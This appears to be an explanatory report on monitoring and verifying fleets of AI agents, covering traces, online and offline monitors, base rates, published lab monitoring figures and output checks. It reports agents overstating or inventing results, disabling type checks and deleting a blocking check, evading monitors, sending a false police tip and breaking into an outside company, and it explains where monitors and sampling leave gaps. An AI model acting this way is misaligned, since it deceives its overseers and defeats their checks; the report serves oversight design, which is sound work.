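An agent's closing summary is weak evidence of what it did, because the agent may be mistaken or may have followed a planted instruction. A trace is better evidence, but it often comes from the same software that runs the agent and can fail along with it. If Anthropic's Agent SDK cannot reach the server that collects its records, by default it drops the records without raising an error in the application, and the agent keeps running. Unsent records are also lost if the process is killed.

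A trace can be incomplete even when tracing works. When a tool call in Claude Code raises an error, the trace omits its output text, although the execution span shows that the call failed. A settings file in a code repository can switch off one kind of record unless an administrator or the person who starts the program has set that option elsewhere. An agent with permission to edit the repository could presumably change that file by accident, or because an attacker told it to.

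The layer should therefore also collect records from the tools and infrastructure that agents use. In the refund case, the payment database can log each query it receives, and the test server can log each test run. If an agent reports that its tests passed but the test server has no matching run, an operator should find out why. This comparison works best if agents have their own credentials, since operators cannot tell from a log whether an agent or an employee acted if both use the same password.

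Independent logs also let a team measure coverage, the share of agent activity included in a check. If the tools log 10,000 calls from agents in a day and the traces contain 9,400 of them, coverage is 94% and someone should look for the other 600.

Some of this recording requires no change to the programs. In October, OpenTelemetry's *Blog* (2026) announced version 1.0.0 of a tool that records Linux programs as they run, and CNCF's *Telemetry that matters* (2026) recommends this general approach for third-party software whose code a team cannot access. These records may show that a program contacted a server but not why, so they are most useful when they include the agent's trace identifier.

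An empty dashboard can mean that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting, as another post on OpenTelemetry's blog notes. A short signal sent at fixed intervals from each agent's process helps supervisors tell which.

### Whether monitoring at scale exists yet

Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, argue that the infrastructure for monitoring agents in real time does not exist in any mature form, given the number and complexity of the agents in use, although regulators and AI developers now assume that organisations can do it. In their example, a bank's agents check new clients' identities, credit histories and compliance risks. If the bank logs every model call, reasoning step, tool call and exchange between agents, they say, keeping and processing the data becomes impractical. Even a bank willing to pay for this would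 not have the full record, because different companies hold parts of it and do not share them.

The storage estimate above suggests that processing is the larger cost. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic's automatic checks on model output once added 23% to computing costs. Anthropic cut this to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a more expensive one only on what the first flagged. Srikumar and Nguyen propose that organisations likewise match monitoring to risk, so that an agent that summarises meetings is monitored less than one that checks loan applications. It makes sense to review low-risk agents less, but low risk is a weaker reason to skip basic spans, which cost little and may be the only record if a supposedly harmless agent misbehaves.

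They also point to network security, where firms may log one packet of data in 1,000. That is enough to detect a flood of traffic, which involves many packets, but it would usually miss a single wrong payment.

The division of records among companies is harder to fix, though some products have improved since July. *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (Smith, 2026) reports that Anthropic added trace export for its models and agents in October 2026, in public beta. OpenAI offers export in OpenTelemetry's format, and Salesforce's *Export Agentforce Session Tracing Data (Beta)* describes a similar service. A bank can use these to bring its providers' traces into its own store. But OpenAI builds a trace only after a turn ends, so the bank can't use it to stop an agent mid-turn, and using these products doesn't require a credit agency to share its logs.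 Srikumar and Nguyen also want a common format that records which model an agent called, which tools it used and what data it accessed. OpenTelemetry's conventions cover much of this, but they are unfinished.

Srikumar and Nguyen consider the objection that organisations should restrict agents instead of watching them, for instance by isolating them from other systems. They reply that restrictions depend on someone predicting the failures, and that monitoring is meant for the failures nobody predicted. The refund case supports them in part. Someone had foreseen that an agent might query the payment database, but no rule covered a patch that subtracts one cent. Automatic monitors have a similar limit, since they mostly find what their designers thought to look for. With a full record, an operator can at least search later for something nobody had thought of when the agent ran.

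## Choosing what a person needs to see

Operators search the record only once they suspect something. Until then, automatic monitors have to pick out the few cases a person needs to see. An online monitor checks an action before the agent carries it out and can block it, while an offline monitor reviews the record afterwards.

### Online and offline monitors

| | Online monitor | Offline monitor |
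|---|---|---|
| Delay | Holds up every action, usually for seconds | Holds up nothing, but may find a fault minutes or weeks later |
| Evidence | The run so far and the proposed action | The whole run, its results and other agents' runs |
| Power to stop an action | Can block it | Can only stop later actions or prompt a repair |
| Computing cost | One quick check per action | One review per run or per sampled run, which can be slow and thorough |
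| Cost of a false alarm | Interrupts an agent that did nothing wrong | Uses up review time |

Claude Duet, an Anthropic agent that handles tasks in people's accounts while they are away, has two kinds of online monitors. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (2026), one automatic check compares each action with what the user intended. It runs outside the model doing the work, to protect the check from instructions hidden in web pages. The other looks for sensitive information in outgoing messages. If it blocks a message, Duet can remove the sensitive part and submit a new version for approval. Anthropic acknowledges that these checks may miss sensitive information or flag harmless messages.

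An online monitor has to decide before all the evidence exists. In the refund case, it could catch the forbidden database query but not the one-cent patch, which was an ordinary file edit. An offline monitor could compare the finished patch and the test results with the agent's claim that it had fixed the fault.

However, offline review may come too late. Srikumar and Nguyen mention an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone caught it. An offline monitor that reads each run every few minutes can stop an agent that is slowly copying a large database, but it can't undo a payment the agent has already sent. Irreversible actions therefore need an online check, even an imperfect one.

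*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) cites a finding by Arike and colleagues that monitors often do better when they receive less evidence, perhaps because the line that matters is harder to find in a long transcript (the text record of a run). The benchmark paper also distinguishes monitors that judge the content of a conversation from those that judge the agent's action. Many ready-made "guard models" judge content, labeling text as safe or unsafe according to a policy. They could therefore pass a polite email to every customer that nobody asked the agent to send. The guard models in the paper's experiments also had no category for an agent that obeys a planted instruction.

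### Tiers and what they cost

Most organisations can't afford to have a large model read everything, so they arrange checks in tiers. Written rules cost almost nothing to run and settle the clear cases, such as an agent reading a file in its own copy of the code. A classifier, a small model trained to sort cases into categories, scores the rest. A larger model reads the high-scoring cases and passes any it can't dismiss to a person.

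Without such a filter, people spend most of their attention on harmless requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts, so most of these interruptions don't change what the agent does. Auto mode uses classifiers to reduce the number of prompts.

The cost of two tiers is easy to calculate:

cost per case = cost of first check + share flagged × cost of second check

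*AutoRAS* (2026), a paper on making groups of agents more robust, tested four models as monitors against human labels. Its researchers labelled 100 runs by hand for nine types of failure, which gave 900 yes-or-no judgements. GPT-4o-mini, an older small model, agreed with the human labels 94.9% of the time and cost $0.31, while GPT-5.4 agreed 96.4% of the time and cost $4.89.

If each of those costs covers all 100 runs, a million similar runs would cost about $3,100 with the small model and $48,900 with the large one. Using the small model on every run and the large one only on the 1% that the small model flagged would cost about $3,600, or 7% of the cost of using the large model throughout. If the small model flagged 10%, the total would be about $8,000.

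The same formula applies to Anthropic's checks on model output, which once added 23% to computing costs and now add about 1%. If the expensive check still costs as much per case as before, it runs on at most about 4% of the traffic, even if the light check is free.

A more expensive monitor is not necessarily better. DeepSeek-V3.2 agreed with the human labels 96.2% of the time in the same test and cost only $0.17. The runs came from exam questions and mathematics problems, which are very different from the work of agents with access to a payment system.

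Accuracy alone doesn't show which errors a monitor makes. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test of language models as monitors, reports misses and false alarms separately. A very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, had a high miss rate but raised relatively few false alarms. GPT-5-Mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash missed less but raised moderately more false alarms. A model that rarely flags anything will raise few false alarms even if it is a poor monitor, so a team choosing a monitor needs both figures.

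In the first tier, misses matter more than false alarms. A false alarm costs a few cents of extra computing, but a case the first tier misses never reaches the later tiers.

### Why most flags are false

The base rate is the share of all cases that are serious. If it is very low, even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms.

Suppose a fleet produces a million transcripts, of which 20 are serious. A monitor catches 90% of the serious ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It finds 18 serious cases, but it also flags about 10,000 harmless ones, so only one flag in about 560 is real. In general,

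share of flags that are real = b × c / (b × c + (1 − b) × w)

where b is the base rate, c the share of serious cases that the monitor catches, and w the share of harmless cases it wrongly flags. Here b is 0.00002, and the answer is 0.18%.

A second stage of the same quality can recheck the flags. If its errors are independent of the first stage's, it keeps 90% of the 18 real cases and 1% of the 10,000 false ones, which leaves about 116 flags, 16 of them real. At five minutes a flag, people would spend less than ten hours reading these, compared with about 835 hours for the first stage's flags. But the second stage also misses two more real cases, so the fleet's operators never see four of the 20.

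The assumption that the two stages make independent errors is optimistic. Two language models may both mistake an authorised deletion of old tests for sabotage, in which case the second stage confirms the first stage's false alarm instead of removing it.

| Arrangement | Flags left | Real | Reading time at 5 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stage | 10,018 | 18 | 835 hours |
| Two stages, independent errors | 116 | 16 | 10 hours |
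| Two stages that share a tenth of their false alarms | 1,106 | 16 | 92 hours |
| Two stages with identical errors | 10,018 | 18 | 835 hours |

If the stages share only a tenth of their false alarms, people have more than nine times as much to read as they would if the stages were independent.

Shared misses are harmful when a team relies on the second monitor to catch what the first one misses. Suppose both monitors read all million transcripts, each misses 10% of the serious cases, and a person reviews anything that either one flags. If their errors are independent, both miss the same case only 1% of the time, so the pair would usually catch all 20 serious cases. If they miss the same cases, the pair catches 18, as many as one monitor alone, even though the operator pays for two and may feel safer.

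Overlap of this kind is likely. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) notes that developers often build monitors from their own internal models. A monitor that shares training with the agent may also treat the same things as normal. Using a different prompt for each stage probably won't change this much, but giving each stage different evidence should help more. For instance, the first stage could read the agent's transcript and the second could compare it with the database's log.

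The same monitor is much more useful for common faults. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found that around 2% contained a severe case of misrepresented success, with a similar rate for evading monitoring. At a base rate of 2%, a million transcripts contain 20,000 severe cases. The monitor would catch 18,000 of them and raise 9,800 false alarms, so almost two thirds of its flags would be real. A vendor's claim that "most alerts are genuine" therefore means little unless the vendor also gives the base rate in its test.

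### Anthropic's figures for August 2026

*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic released in September 2026, includes data on the company's oversight of its own agents. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. An online monitor screened all their actions, usually within seconds, before they ran. It blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

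That makes about 21,000 blocks in August, or nearly 700 a day. If all the decisions came from those 30,000 agents, each agent made one about every 80 seconds. At that rate, an agent working nonstop would be blocked roughly once every six weeks, and a two-second check on each decision would slow it by 2.5%.

Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic's offline monitor flags one to two transcripts in every 1,000, or roughly 100,000 a week. These go through further automatic review, and people see about 50 of the highest-priority cases a week. At half an hour each, those cases would take 25 hours, which one person could manage in a week. Reading all 100,000 flagged transcripts, even at five minutes each, would take more than 200 full-time reviewers.

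So only one flag in 2,000 reaches a person. A second stage that wrongly kept 1% of false alarms, as in the example above, would still pass on about 1,000 transcripts a week. Anthropic's later stages must either be far more selective than that or rank the cases and send people only the top ones. If they rank cases, the cut-off may depend on how much time reviewers have. We can't tell from the published count whether the 51st case was harmless or just ranked too low to be reviewed.

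Even if every block in August was a mistake, the online monitor wrongly stopped only about one action in 47,000. A monitor that wrongly blocked 1% of actions would have stopped ten million. But a monitor can block few actions simply by letting more through, so the low rate is not evidence that this one catches much.

Above all, the figures can't show how many serious cases the monitors missed. Suppose 50 cases reach people in a week, all of them serious, after passing through two automatic stages. Anthropic would publish the same figure whether each stage caught 90% of the serious cases it received, missing about 12 in total, or only half, missing about 150.

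Full coverage does not show that monitors would detect an agent acting against its developer, and monika_j and Hobbhahn treat the two as separate claims. Park (2026), in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, a Korean summary of Anthropic's measurements, says that outsiders would need published detection rates for known misbehaviour and independent attempts to defeat the monitors to verify the measurements. Anthropic says it will let outside evaluators from several organisations verify such figures.

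It is also unclear what counts as a transcript. If 100,000 flags are one or two transcripts in every 1,000, the offline monitor reads between 50 and 100 million transcripts a week. The agents make about 225 million decisions a week, or two to five per transcript. Either a transcript is often a fragment of a run, such as a short job by a subagent, or the offline monitor also covers agents outside this platform. If transcripts are fragments, a harmful course of action might be spread across several of them and not be noticeable in any one.

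This also makes it hard to compare Anthropic's flag rate with Zhang's 2%, which is at least ten times higher. Anthropic's agents may behave better, or its monitor may flag only more serious offences or miss more of them. Coding-agent sessions may also be much longer than Anthropic's transcripts, leaving more chances for something to go wrong. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports the company's view that individual agents rarely misbehave, but that a single decision could have greater consequences as automation increases.

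Anthropic has missed things elsewhere. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes how Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide while working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It sent the tip on 18 July, and the police department says Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days later. Nothing shows that this agent ran on the platform behind the August figures, so the case does not contradict them. But it does show that full coverage of one platform can be a poor guide to a company as a whole.

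Sampling explains some of the other delays. According to Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026), Anthropic reviewed only a 0.2% sample of some traffic, including the traffic that contained the incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations. At that rate, an incident that left traces in ten transcripts would have about a 2% chance of appearing in the sample.

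### OpenAI's internal monitoring

Diario TI also describes the system that OpenAI presented in October 2026, which has four layers:

1. Probes read the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text.
2. A reviewing model examines the conversation and the chain of thought, the reasoning that the agent's model writes out as it works.
3. An investigating agent reconstructs the case.
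4. For sensitive work, the system compares the result with network logs.

An organisation that rents a model over the internet usually has no access to its activations and may not receive its full reasoning, so it could copy only part of this approach. The network logs are the easiest layer to copy and the most independent of the model, since the first three layers all depend on what the model computes or writes. Diario TI notes that the AI companies themselves consider reading a model's reasoning a fragile method.

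OpenAI expanded the system after a group of its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July. The company says that when it replayed the incident, its current monitors would have raised an alert more than 30 hours before the breach. This is encouraging, but OpenAI knew what the incident looked like when it improved the monitors, so the replay is weaker evidence that they would catch a kind of incident nobody has seen.

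An early alert is also of little use if nobody receives it. Outside the training of its most advanced models, OpenAI's alerts reach the responsible people only during office hours, and the company has switched them off for internal Codex traffic. An alert sent at 6 p.m. on a Friday and received at 9 a.m. on Monday is delayed by 63 hours, more than twice the lead in the replay.

The two companies' coverage is hard to compare. OpenAI says it monitors every evaluation, every environment with tools and every run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) for models at least as capable as its flagship, GPT-6 Astra. However, two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, found that about 10% of the Codex traffic OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July. OpenAI says it has since fixed most of the flaws they found. A gap of that size matters as much as the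 quality of the monitor. If a tenth of the traffic never reaches it, a monitor that catches 90% of the serious cases it receives catches 81% of all serious cases.

### Signals visible only across the fleet

Monitors that judge one run at a time can miss a fault that affects every run slightly. *Fleet Health for AI Agents*, a post on the personal engineering blog tianpan.co, points out that agents using the same provider all depend on the same model, so if its quality drops without an error message, they all get worse together. The post recommends automatically scoring the quality of 1–2% of the work and tracking the scores over days and weeks, but it gives no source for these percentages.

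Suppose a model update raises the share of faulty results from 5% to 8% in the earlier fleet of 100 agents, which takes 10,000 turns a day. A 2% sample contains 200 turns a day, with about 10 faults before the update and 16 after it. Even without the update, chance alone would produce 16 or more faults on roughly one day in 20, so the operator can't yet tell whether the fault rate has risen. After a week, the sample contains about 112 faults instead of 70, which is very unlikely to be chance. By then, the fleet has produced about 2,100 more faulty results than it would have without the update.

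The operator can find out much sooner whether the update causes more faults by giving it to a tenth of the fleet first and scoring everything those agents do. They complete 1,000 turns on the first day, with about 80 faults instead of the expected 50. That is strong evidence against the update, after only 30 extra faulty results. The fleet's overall fault rate would rise only from 5% to 5.3%, too little to notice in a small sample. This is why tianpan.co recommends separate quality figures for each version of the model, the instructions and the tools.

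The scoring model should not be updated at the same time as the agents, because it may start to accept the faults that the agents have begun to make.

A jump in spending can also be a warning, since an agent that repeats the same step for hours uses many tokens. tianpan.co suggests an alert when the fleet's token use exceeds three times its recent average. But in a fleet of 100 similar agents, one agent that uses 50 times its normal amount raises the total by only 49%, far too little to trigger that alert. Limits on individual agents can miss problems too. If an update doubles every agent's token use, the bill doubles, but no agent exceeds three times its own average. A team therefore needs a limit for each agent and a tighter one for the fleet.

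Harm is harder to catch when it comes from small steps by several agents. Suppose one agent copies a customer table to a test server to reproduce a fault. A second sets up a nightly export of everything on the test server to a shared folder. A third makes the folder public because a contractor can't open it. Together they have published the customers' data, but each had permission and a sensible reason, so a monitor that reads one run at a time finds nothing to flag.

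Mint reports that Anthropic designed its monitoring to catch both immediate threats and behaviour that develops gradually across several agents. The August figures count decisions and transcripts, so they don't measure how often the monitoring succeeds at this. Comparing every agent with every other is hardly practical, since 30,000 agents form about 450 million pairs. Grouping the records by the file, table or password that the agents used takes less computation. In the example, software that follows copies of the customer table from one span to the next would group the three steps, and a larger model could then judge them as one case.

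A monitor can catch some combined effects just by counting. If each agent may read 1,000 customer records a day, 40 agents can read 40,000 without any exceeding its limit, so the monitor has to add up the total as well. It can also count contacts between agents. According to Diario TI, OpenAI's agents were sharing flaws weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Agents that cooperate on a task exchange messages all the time, so an alert on every message would be useless. But if agents with unrelated tasks start messaging each other, an operator should probably see the first few messages.

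## Checking outputs before a person reads them

A monitor looks for harmful actions, but an agent can follow every rule and still produce a wrong invoice or a broken patch. The supervisory layer therefore also checks results before they reach an operator, who has time to review only some of them. As with monitors, the checks that use the fewest resources should run first. The table lists four kinds of check, roughly in that order, for an agent that enters suppliers' invoices into a company's accounts.

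| Check | Example | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Every field is present, and the currency is one of three permitted codes | Other software can read the output | Whether any value is true |
| Relations | Net amount plus VAT equals the total, and the supplier exists in the database | The values agree with each other and with those records | Whether they all rest on the same mistake |
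| Behaviour | A trial copy of the accounts accepts the entry and still balances | The output works in the cases tried | Cases nobody tried |
| Judgement by a second model | Another model compares the entry with the scanned invoice | The second model found no fault | Whether it makes the same mistakes as the agent |

Structural validation compares an output with explicit rules about its form, relations and behaviour. Each rejection identifies the rule that the output broke, and the same output should get the same verdict every time. A model's judgement guarantees neither. Structural checks usually take fewer resources than a model's judgement, though building a large program can take more than asking a small model about it. Even then, a failed build needs less interpretation than the model's answer.

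### How constrained decoding works

A language model writes one token at a time. A model that should supply a currency code may write "euros" instead, or add a polite sentence that the accounting software cannot read. Constrained decoding prevents this while the model is writing:

1. Before the model starts, software turns the required format, called a schema, into a map of what may follow what.
2. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token it knows.
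3. The software sets the probability to zero for every token that would break the format.
4. It scales up the remaining probabilities until they add up to 100%, then picks a token.
5. It moves to the next place on the map and repeats steps 2 to 4 until the output is complete.

Suppose the schema permits only EUR, USD and GBP, and each is a single token. The model assigns a probability of 60% to "unknown", 25% to EUR, 10% to USD and 5% to GBP. The software removes "unknown" and divides the other three probabilities by their total, 0.4, which gives EUR 62.5%, USD 25% and GBP 12.5%. The output is certain to contain a valid code, although the model's most likely answer was "unknown". A schema should therefore include a value such as "not stated" wherever information may be missing.

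The guarantee also fails if the model reaches its length limit before it finishes, and it covers only what the schema can express. Schemas usually specify types and permitted values, but not that three amounts must add up.

### A valid invoice with the wrong amount

Suppose a supplier charges €1,420.00 plus 19% VAT, and the agent swaps two digits.

| Field | Schema requires | On the invoice | Agent's output |
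|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier number | Six digits | 204417 | 204417 |
| Currency | EUR, USD or GBP | EUR | EUR |
| Net amount | Number with two decimals | 1420.00 | 1240.00 |
| VAT | Number with two decimals | 269.80 | 235.60 |
| Total | Number with two decimals | 1689.80 | 1475.60 |

The output fits the schema, but the company would underpay the supplier by €214.20. A check that net amount plus VAT equals the total also passes, because the agent calculated the VAT and the total from the net amount it had misread. If it had copied them from the invoice, the sum would have been €180 less than the total and the check would have failed.

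Relation checks are therefore strongest when they compare the output with something the agent did not produce, such as the purchase order for €1,420.00. Checks on references have a similar limit, because a program can confirm that a contract contains the clause an agent cites but not that the clause supports the agent's claim.

### What tests establish

Software is comparatively easy to check because tests, builds and trial runs show what it does. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study of agents already in use, describes coding agents as a rare case in which compilers and test suites can verify the work quickly. Agents that handle insurance cases get their feedback much later, when the company loses money or a patient's approval is delayed.

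Even good tests cover only part of what makes software acceptable. METR (2025) reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by now an old model, passed the tests written by a project's own maintainers on 38% of its tasks. METR also reviewed some of the model's proposed changes by hand and found none ready to merge as they stood. Newer models surely do better, but part of the gap is likely to remain because tests don't measure whether the next engineer will understand the code.

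### Fixing the criteria before the work begins

An agent that sets its own criteria for finished work can fit them to its result. In the refund case, the agent wrote a test for one customer's order and then a patch that was right for that order. The operator could have set the criteria in three lines before the run: every full refund equals the payment, the tax reports do not change, and all existing tests still pass.

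Criteria set at the start also protect against errors in delegation. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In ten of them, a managing agent had passed on a garbled or different task, so the other agents never saw the real question. A check against the task as the agents received it would approve a good answer to the wrong question, so the layer should compare the result with the operator's original request. The paper estimates that explicit terms fixed at the start could have addressed the error in 67% of the 95 runs.

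The agent must not be able to edit the criteria, or it can pass by weakening them. Zhang reports that one agent wrote a loop that switched off type checking at the top of every test file in two directories, because this would "quickly resolve the problem". Another deleted the trigger for an automatic check that had blocked it.

Written instructions alone did not prevent agents from evading monitors. Almost half of the severe cases in the public sessions came from a single user's sessions. Zhang suggests this may be because the user set explicit review rules, which gave agents more to evade.

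The layer should store the criteria where the agent has no permission to write, and apply them to a clean copy of the work with the original tests restored. Some tasks require new tests or changes to old ones, so the layer can accept new tests automatically and show the operator any change to an existing test.

Keeping some tests hidden may also help, since an agent that sees every test can write code that works only on those tests. But the agent needs to know why it failed, and each failure message reveals part of a hidden test. Generating new tests from a rule, as the layer did with a few hundred orders in the refund case, largely avoids this problem.

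### When agents overstate their success

An operator with little time may read only the agent's summary. Zhang's study of 8,600 coding-agent transcripts measured how often agents' claims about their work go beyond the evidence. The transcripts came from public sessions and from sessions at Transluce, which ran the study. A language model collected each agent's claims, looked for evidence in the transcript, and flagged any claim that the evidence contradicted or did not support.

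| | Public sessions (4,788) | Transluce's own sessions (3,627) |
|---|---|---|
| Any overstatement | 34.7% | 5.7% |
| Severe overstatement | 1.8% | 0.1% |

A case counted as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences. In one severe case, an agent had to interview its user before planning a product. The interview tool was broken, and all sixteen questions went unanswered. The agent invented an answer to each and saved a file of "decisions" for other agents to follow. The user then asked where the answers had come from. In a milder case, an agent listed a menu link under "Verified working" although the page was behind a sign-in it could not get past.

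The large gap between the two groups suggests that a team should measure its own rate instead of adopting 1.8%. The public sessions come from *SWE-chat* (2026), which warns that its dataset covers early adopters who chose to publish their logs. The severe rate may also be too low, because the judge had to treat doubtful cases as not severe. Zhang adds that omissions, such as a review the agent never started, are harder to detect than false statements.

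In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 16,118 episodes from 20,574 sessions in which a developer corrected an agent or pushed back. Of these episodes, 22.6% involved inaccurate reports by the agent about its own work. That share grew over time even as the overall rate of episodes fell. The study could not count false reports that nobody questioned. Part of its data came from SWE-chat, so it is not fully independent of Zhang's study.

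The layer can prevent some of this by filling in the status itself. It can take the test result from the test server and the build result from the build system, and put both above the agent's summary. An ordinary program can do this for any claim that has a matching record. Claims such as "the new page is easier to use" still need a person or a second model to check them.

### How far to trust a second model

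Tang and colleagues also compared a model judge with people. GPT-5.4 labelled every episode, and two researchers labelled a sample by hand and settled their differences. On average the model matched the agreed labels 82% of the time. It matched them 96% of the time on whether an episode had ended in a resolution, but only 64% of the time on how severe the damage was. Severity was also hard for the researchers, who initially agreed with each other on 71% of cases. It is therefore safer to ask a judge whether the agent ran the tests after its last edit than whether the work is good.

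The same study shows how many false findings a judge can produce. GPT-5.4's first pass through the sessions found 29,896 episodes, and a second pass rejected 46% of them. In the rejected episodes, the model had flagged behaviour that had not bothered the developer, for example, or attributed a failure to the agent without seeing the files that might have explained it. Experts then read 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% to be genuine.

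Both passes used the same model, so a model can correct many of its own errors when the second question is narrower and about the evidence. But this doesn't show that it can catch an error that it judges correct both times. Zhang instead used models from two companies, with Claude Opus 5 judging the sessions and GPT-5.6 Sol writing the best case against each severe verdict before deciding whether to overturn it. Models from different companies are less likely to miss the same errors, although they may have learned from much of the same text.

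The evidence a judge sees matters at least as much as who made the judge. In 72% of the failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues examined, the record contained something that contradicted the error before the run failed. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on it. One verifying agent noted that the distances for some gyms were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified. The paper cites earlier findings that a verifier with the same information as the worker adds little.

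The paper estimates an independent judge that read the ignored evidence could have caught 74% of the errors, while tests could have caught only 21%. In most of the runs, agents answered questions instead of writing software, so tests would probably catch a larger share of the errors made by coding agents. The estimates come from Claude, a model that read the transcripts. Nobody reran the tasks with a judge in place, and a judge that has the evidence may still overlook it.

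In the invoice case, a judge given only the agent's output has no evidence of an error, because the figures add up. If it is also given the scan, it can find the €1,420.00, unless it misreads the same blurred digits. The agent's own model seems most likely to repeat that mistake, so using a different model as the judge helps. Giving the judge the purchase order helps more.

In Pan and colleagues' interviews, every team that used model judges also had people review outputs. The judge gives each output a confidence score. Experts read the outputs with low scores and a random sample of those with high scores. Without that sample, nobody would see the errors in high-scoring outputs.

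### How many defects get through

Suppose agents produce 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are defective, and three checks run in turn.

| Check | Defects that arrive | Defects caught | Outputs left | Defects left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form | 100 | 30 | 970 | 70 |
| Tests | 70 | 50 | 920 | 20 |
| Second model | 20 | 10 | 910 | 10 |

Ten defects remain among 910 outputs, or about 1.1%, down from 10% at the start. The second model caught the fewest defects, but it caught half of those that reached it, after the other checks had removed the easier ones. The number of defects a check catches is therefore a poor measure of its quality.

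The figures in the table hold only if no check rejects sound work. If each check rejects 2% of the sound outputs it receives, the three together reject 53 of the 900. The rejected work then totals 143 outputs, more than a third of them sound. These mistakes waste time on rework, and an agent may also damage a correct output by "repairing" it until it satisfies a faulty rule. A team should regularly read some of the rejected outputs as well as some of the accepted ones.

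A defect rate of 1.1% also makes the operator's job harder. Someone who reads 20 outputs a day would come across a defect about once every four and a half working days, and as Bainbridge noted, people struggle to pay attention to a display where little happens. The remaining defects also look right, since they passed every check.

Suppose, for illustration, that a reader catches 80% of defects when one output in ten is bad, but only 30% when one in 91 is. Automatic checks would then reduce the number of defects that get past the reader from 20 of the 100 to seven. The checks are worth having, but the reader would go through 910 outputs to find three defects.

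It is probably better to have people read fewer outputs more closely and to tell them what the checks covered. For example, an invoice could carry a note that its figures add up but haven't been compared with the purchase order, so the reader knows where to look. A green tick alone would suggest that the invoice is correct.

### How much work people still review

Human review remains common. Pan and colleagues surveyed people who build agents and analysed 86 systems in production or pilot use. Of the 31 respondents who answered a question about evaluation methods, 74% (about 23) used human evaluation, 52% used model judges and 42% used rules. Pan and colleagues report that the 74% depend primarily on human evaluation, but respondents could choose several methods, so the figure doesn't show that people did most of the checking. Even if the 31 were a random sample, the true share using human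 evaluation could be between about 57% and 86%. The survey dates from 2025, and practice may have changed since.

An agent's accuracy is a poor guide to how much review it needs. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, propose a method, READY, for finding the least review that brings an agent and its reviewers to a required reliability. They gave 16 agent systems 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether someone in intensive care developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave a verdict and stated its confidence as a percentage. Verdicts above a threshold would stand, and the rest would go to a clinician. The reliability of the whole arrangement is then

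reliability = s × a + (1 − s) × h

where s is the share of verdicts accepted without review, a the share of those that are right, and h the share of reviewed cases that end with the right verdict. The researchers set each system's threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. To qualify, a system had to show with 95% confidence that its reliability was at least 76%.

GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases on its own, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To qualify, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed it for 29.6%. In a fleet that produces 1,000 outputs a day, GPT-5.4 would need 96 more reviews a day than Sonnet 5, or eight hours' work at five minutes each.

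Sonnet 5 needed less review than GPT-5.4 because its stated confidence better separated its right verdicts from its wrong ones. Its confidence was higher for a random right verdict than for a random wrong one about 68% of the time, compared with 60% for GPT-5.4 and 50% by chance. About 84% of the verdicts accepted from Sonnet 5 were right, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4. Across all 16 systems, accuracy barely correlated with how well confidence separated right verdicts from wrong ones.

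Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would settle 90% of the cases correctly, but no clinician reviewed the cases in this test. Sonnet 5 would still have qualified if reviewers had been right only 68% of the time, while GPT-5.4 would have qualified only if they had been right at least 81% of the time. An inattentive reviewer could therefore disqualify GPT-5.4 even if the model did not change.

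The share of cases that people must review also depends on the target. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence was the better guide, yet people had to review 61.9% of Qwen's cases and only 33.9% of MiniMax's. Qwen's confidence scores came in such coarse steps that the nearest usable threshold put it far above the target. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values and met the target only when people reviewed every case. Chatrath and colleagues therefore recommend comparing systems across a range of targets.

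A stricter target removes most of the savings. At 85%, more than 90% of every system's cases needed review. An organisation that needs higher reliability than this must improve the agent or find a better signal than its stated confidence, such as a comparison with records the agent did not write.

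## Keeping context from one run to the next

Language models store nothing between calls. Slack's *Managing context in long-run agentic applications* explains that the software calling a model has to send it the complete conversation every time. An agent therefore retains what it has learned about its task only while someone keeps that text and it still fits into the context window.

The program that holds an agent's conversation may crash, or the work may pass to another agent or a person who never saw the conversation. The context window may also fill up, in which case the harness usually asks the model for a summary and continues from that, a process engineers call compaction. Long tasks can go through many summaries. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested agents on tasks such as rebuilding a program from scratch. OpenAI's models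 averaged 15 to 28 summaries per run when the harness summarised at 160,000 tokens.

### What repeated summaries do to a fact

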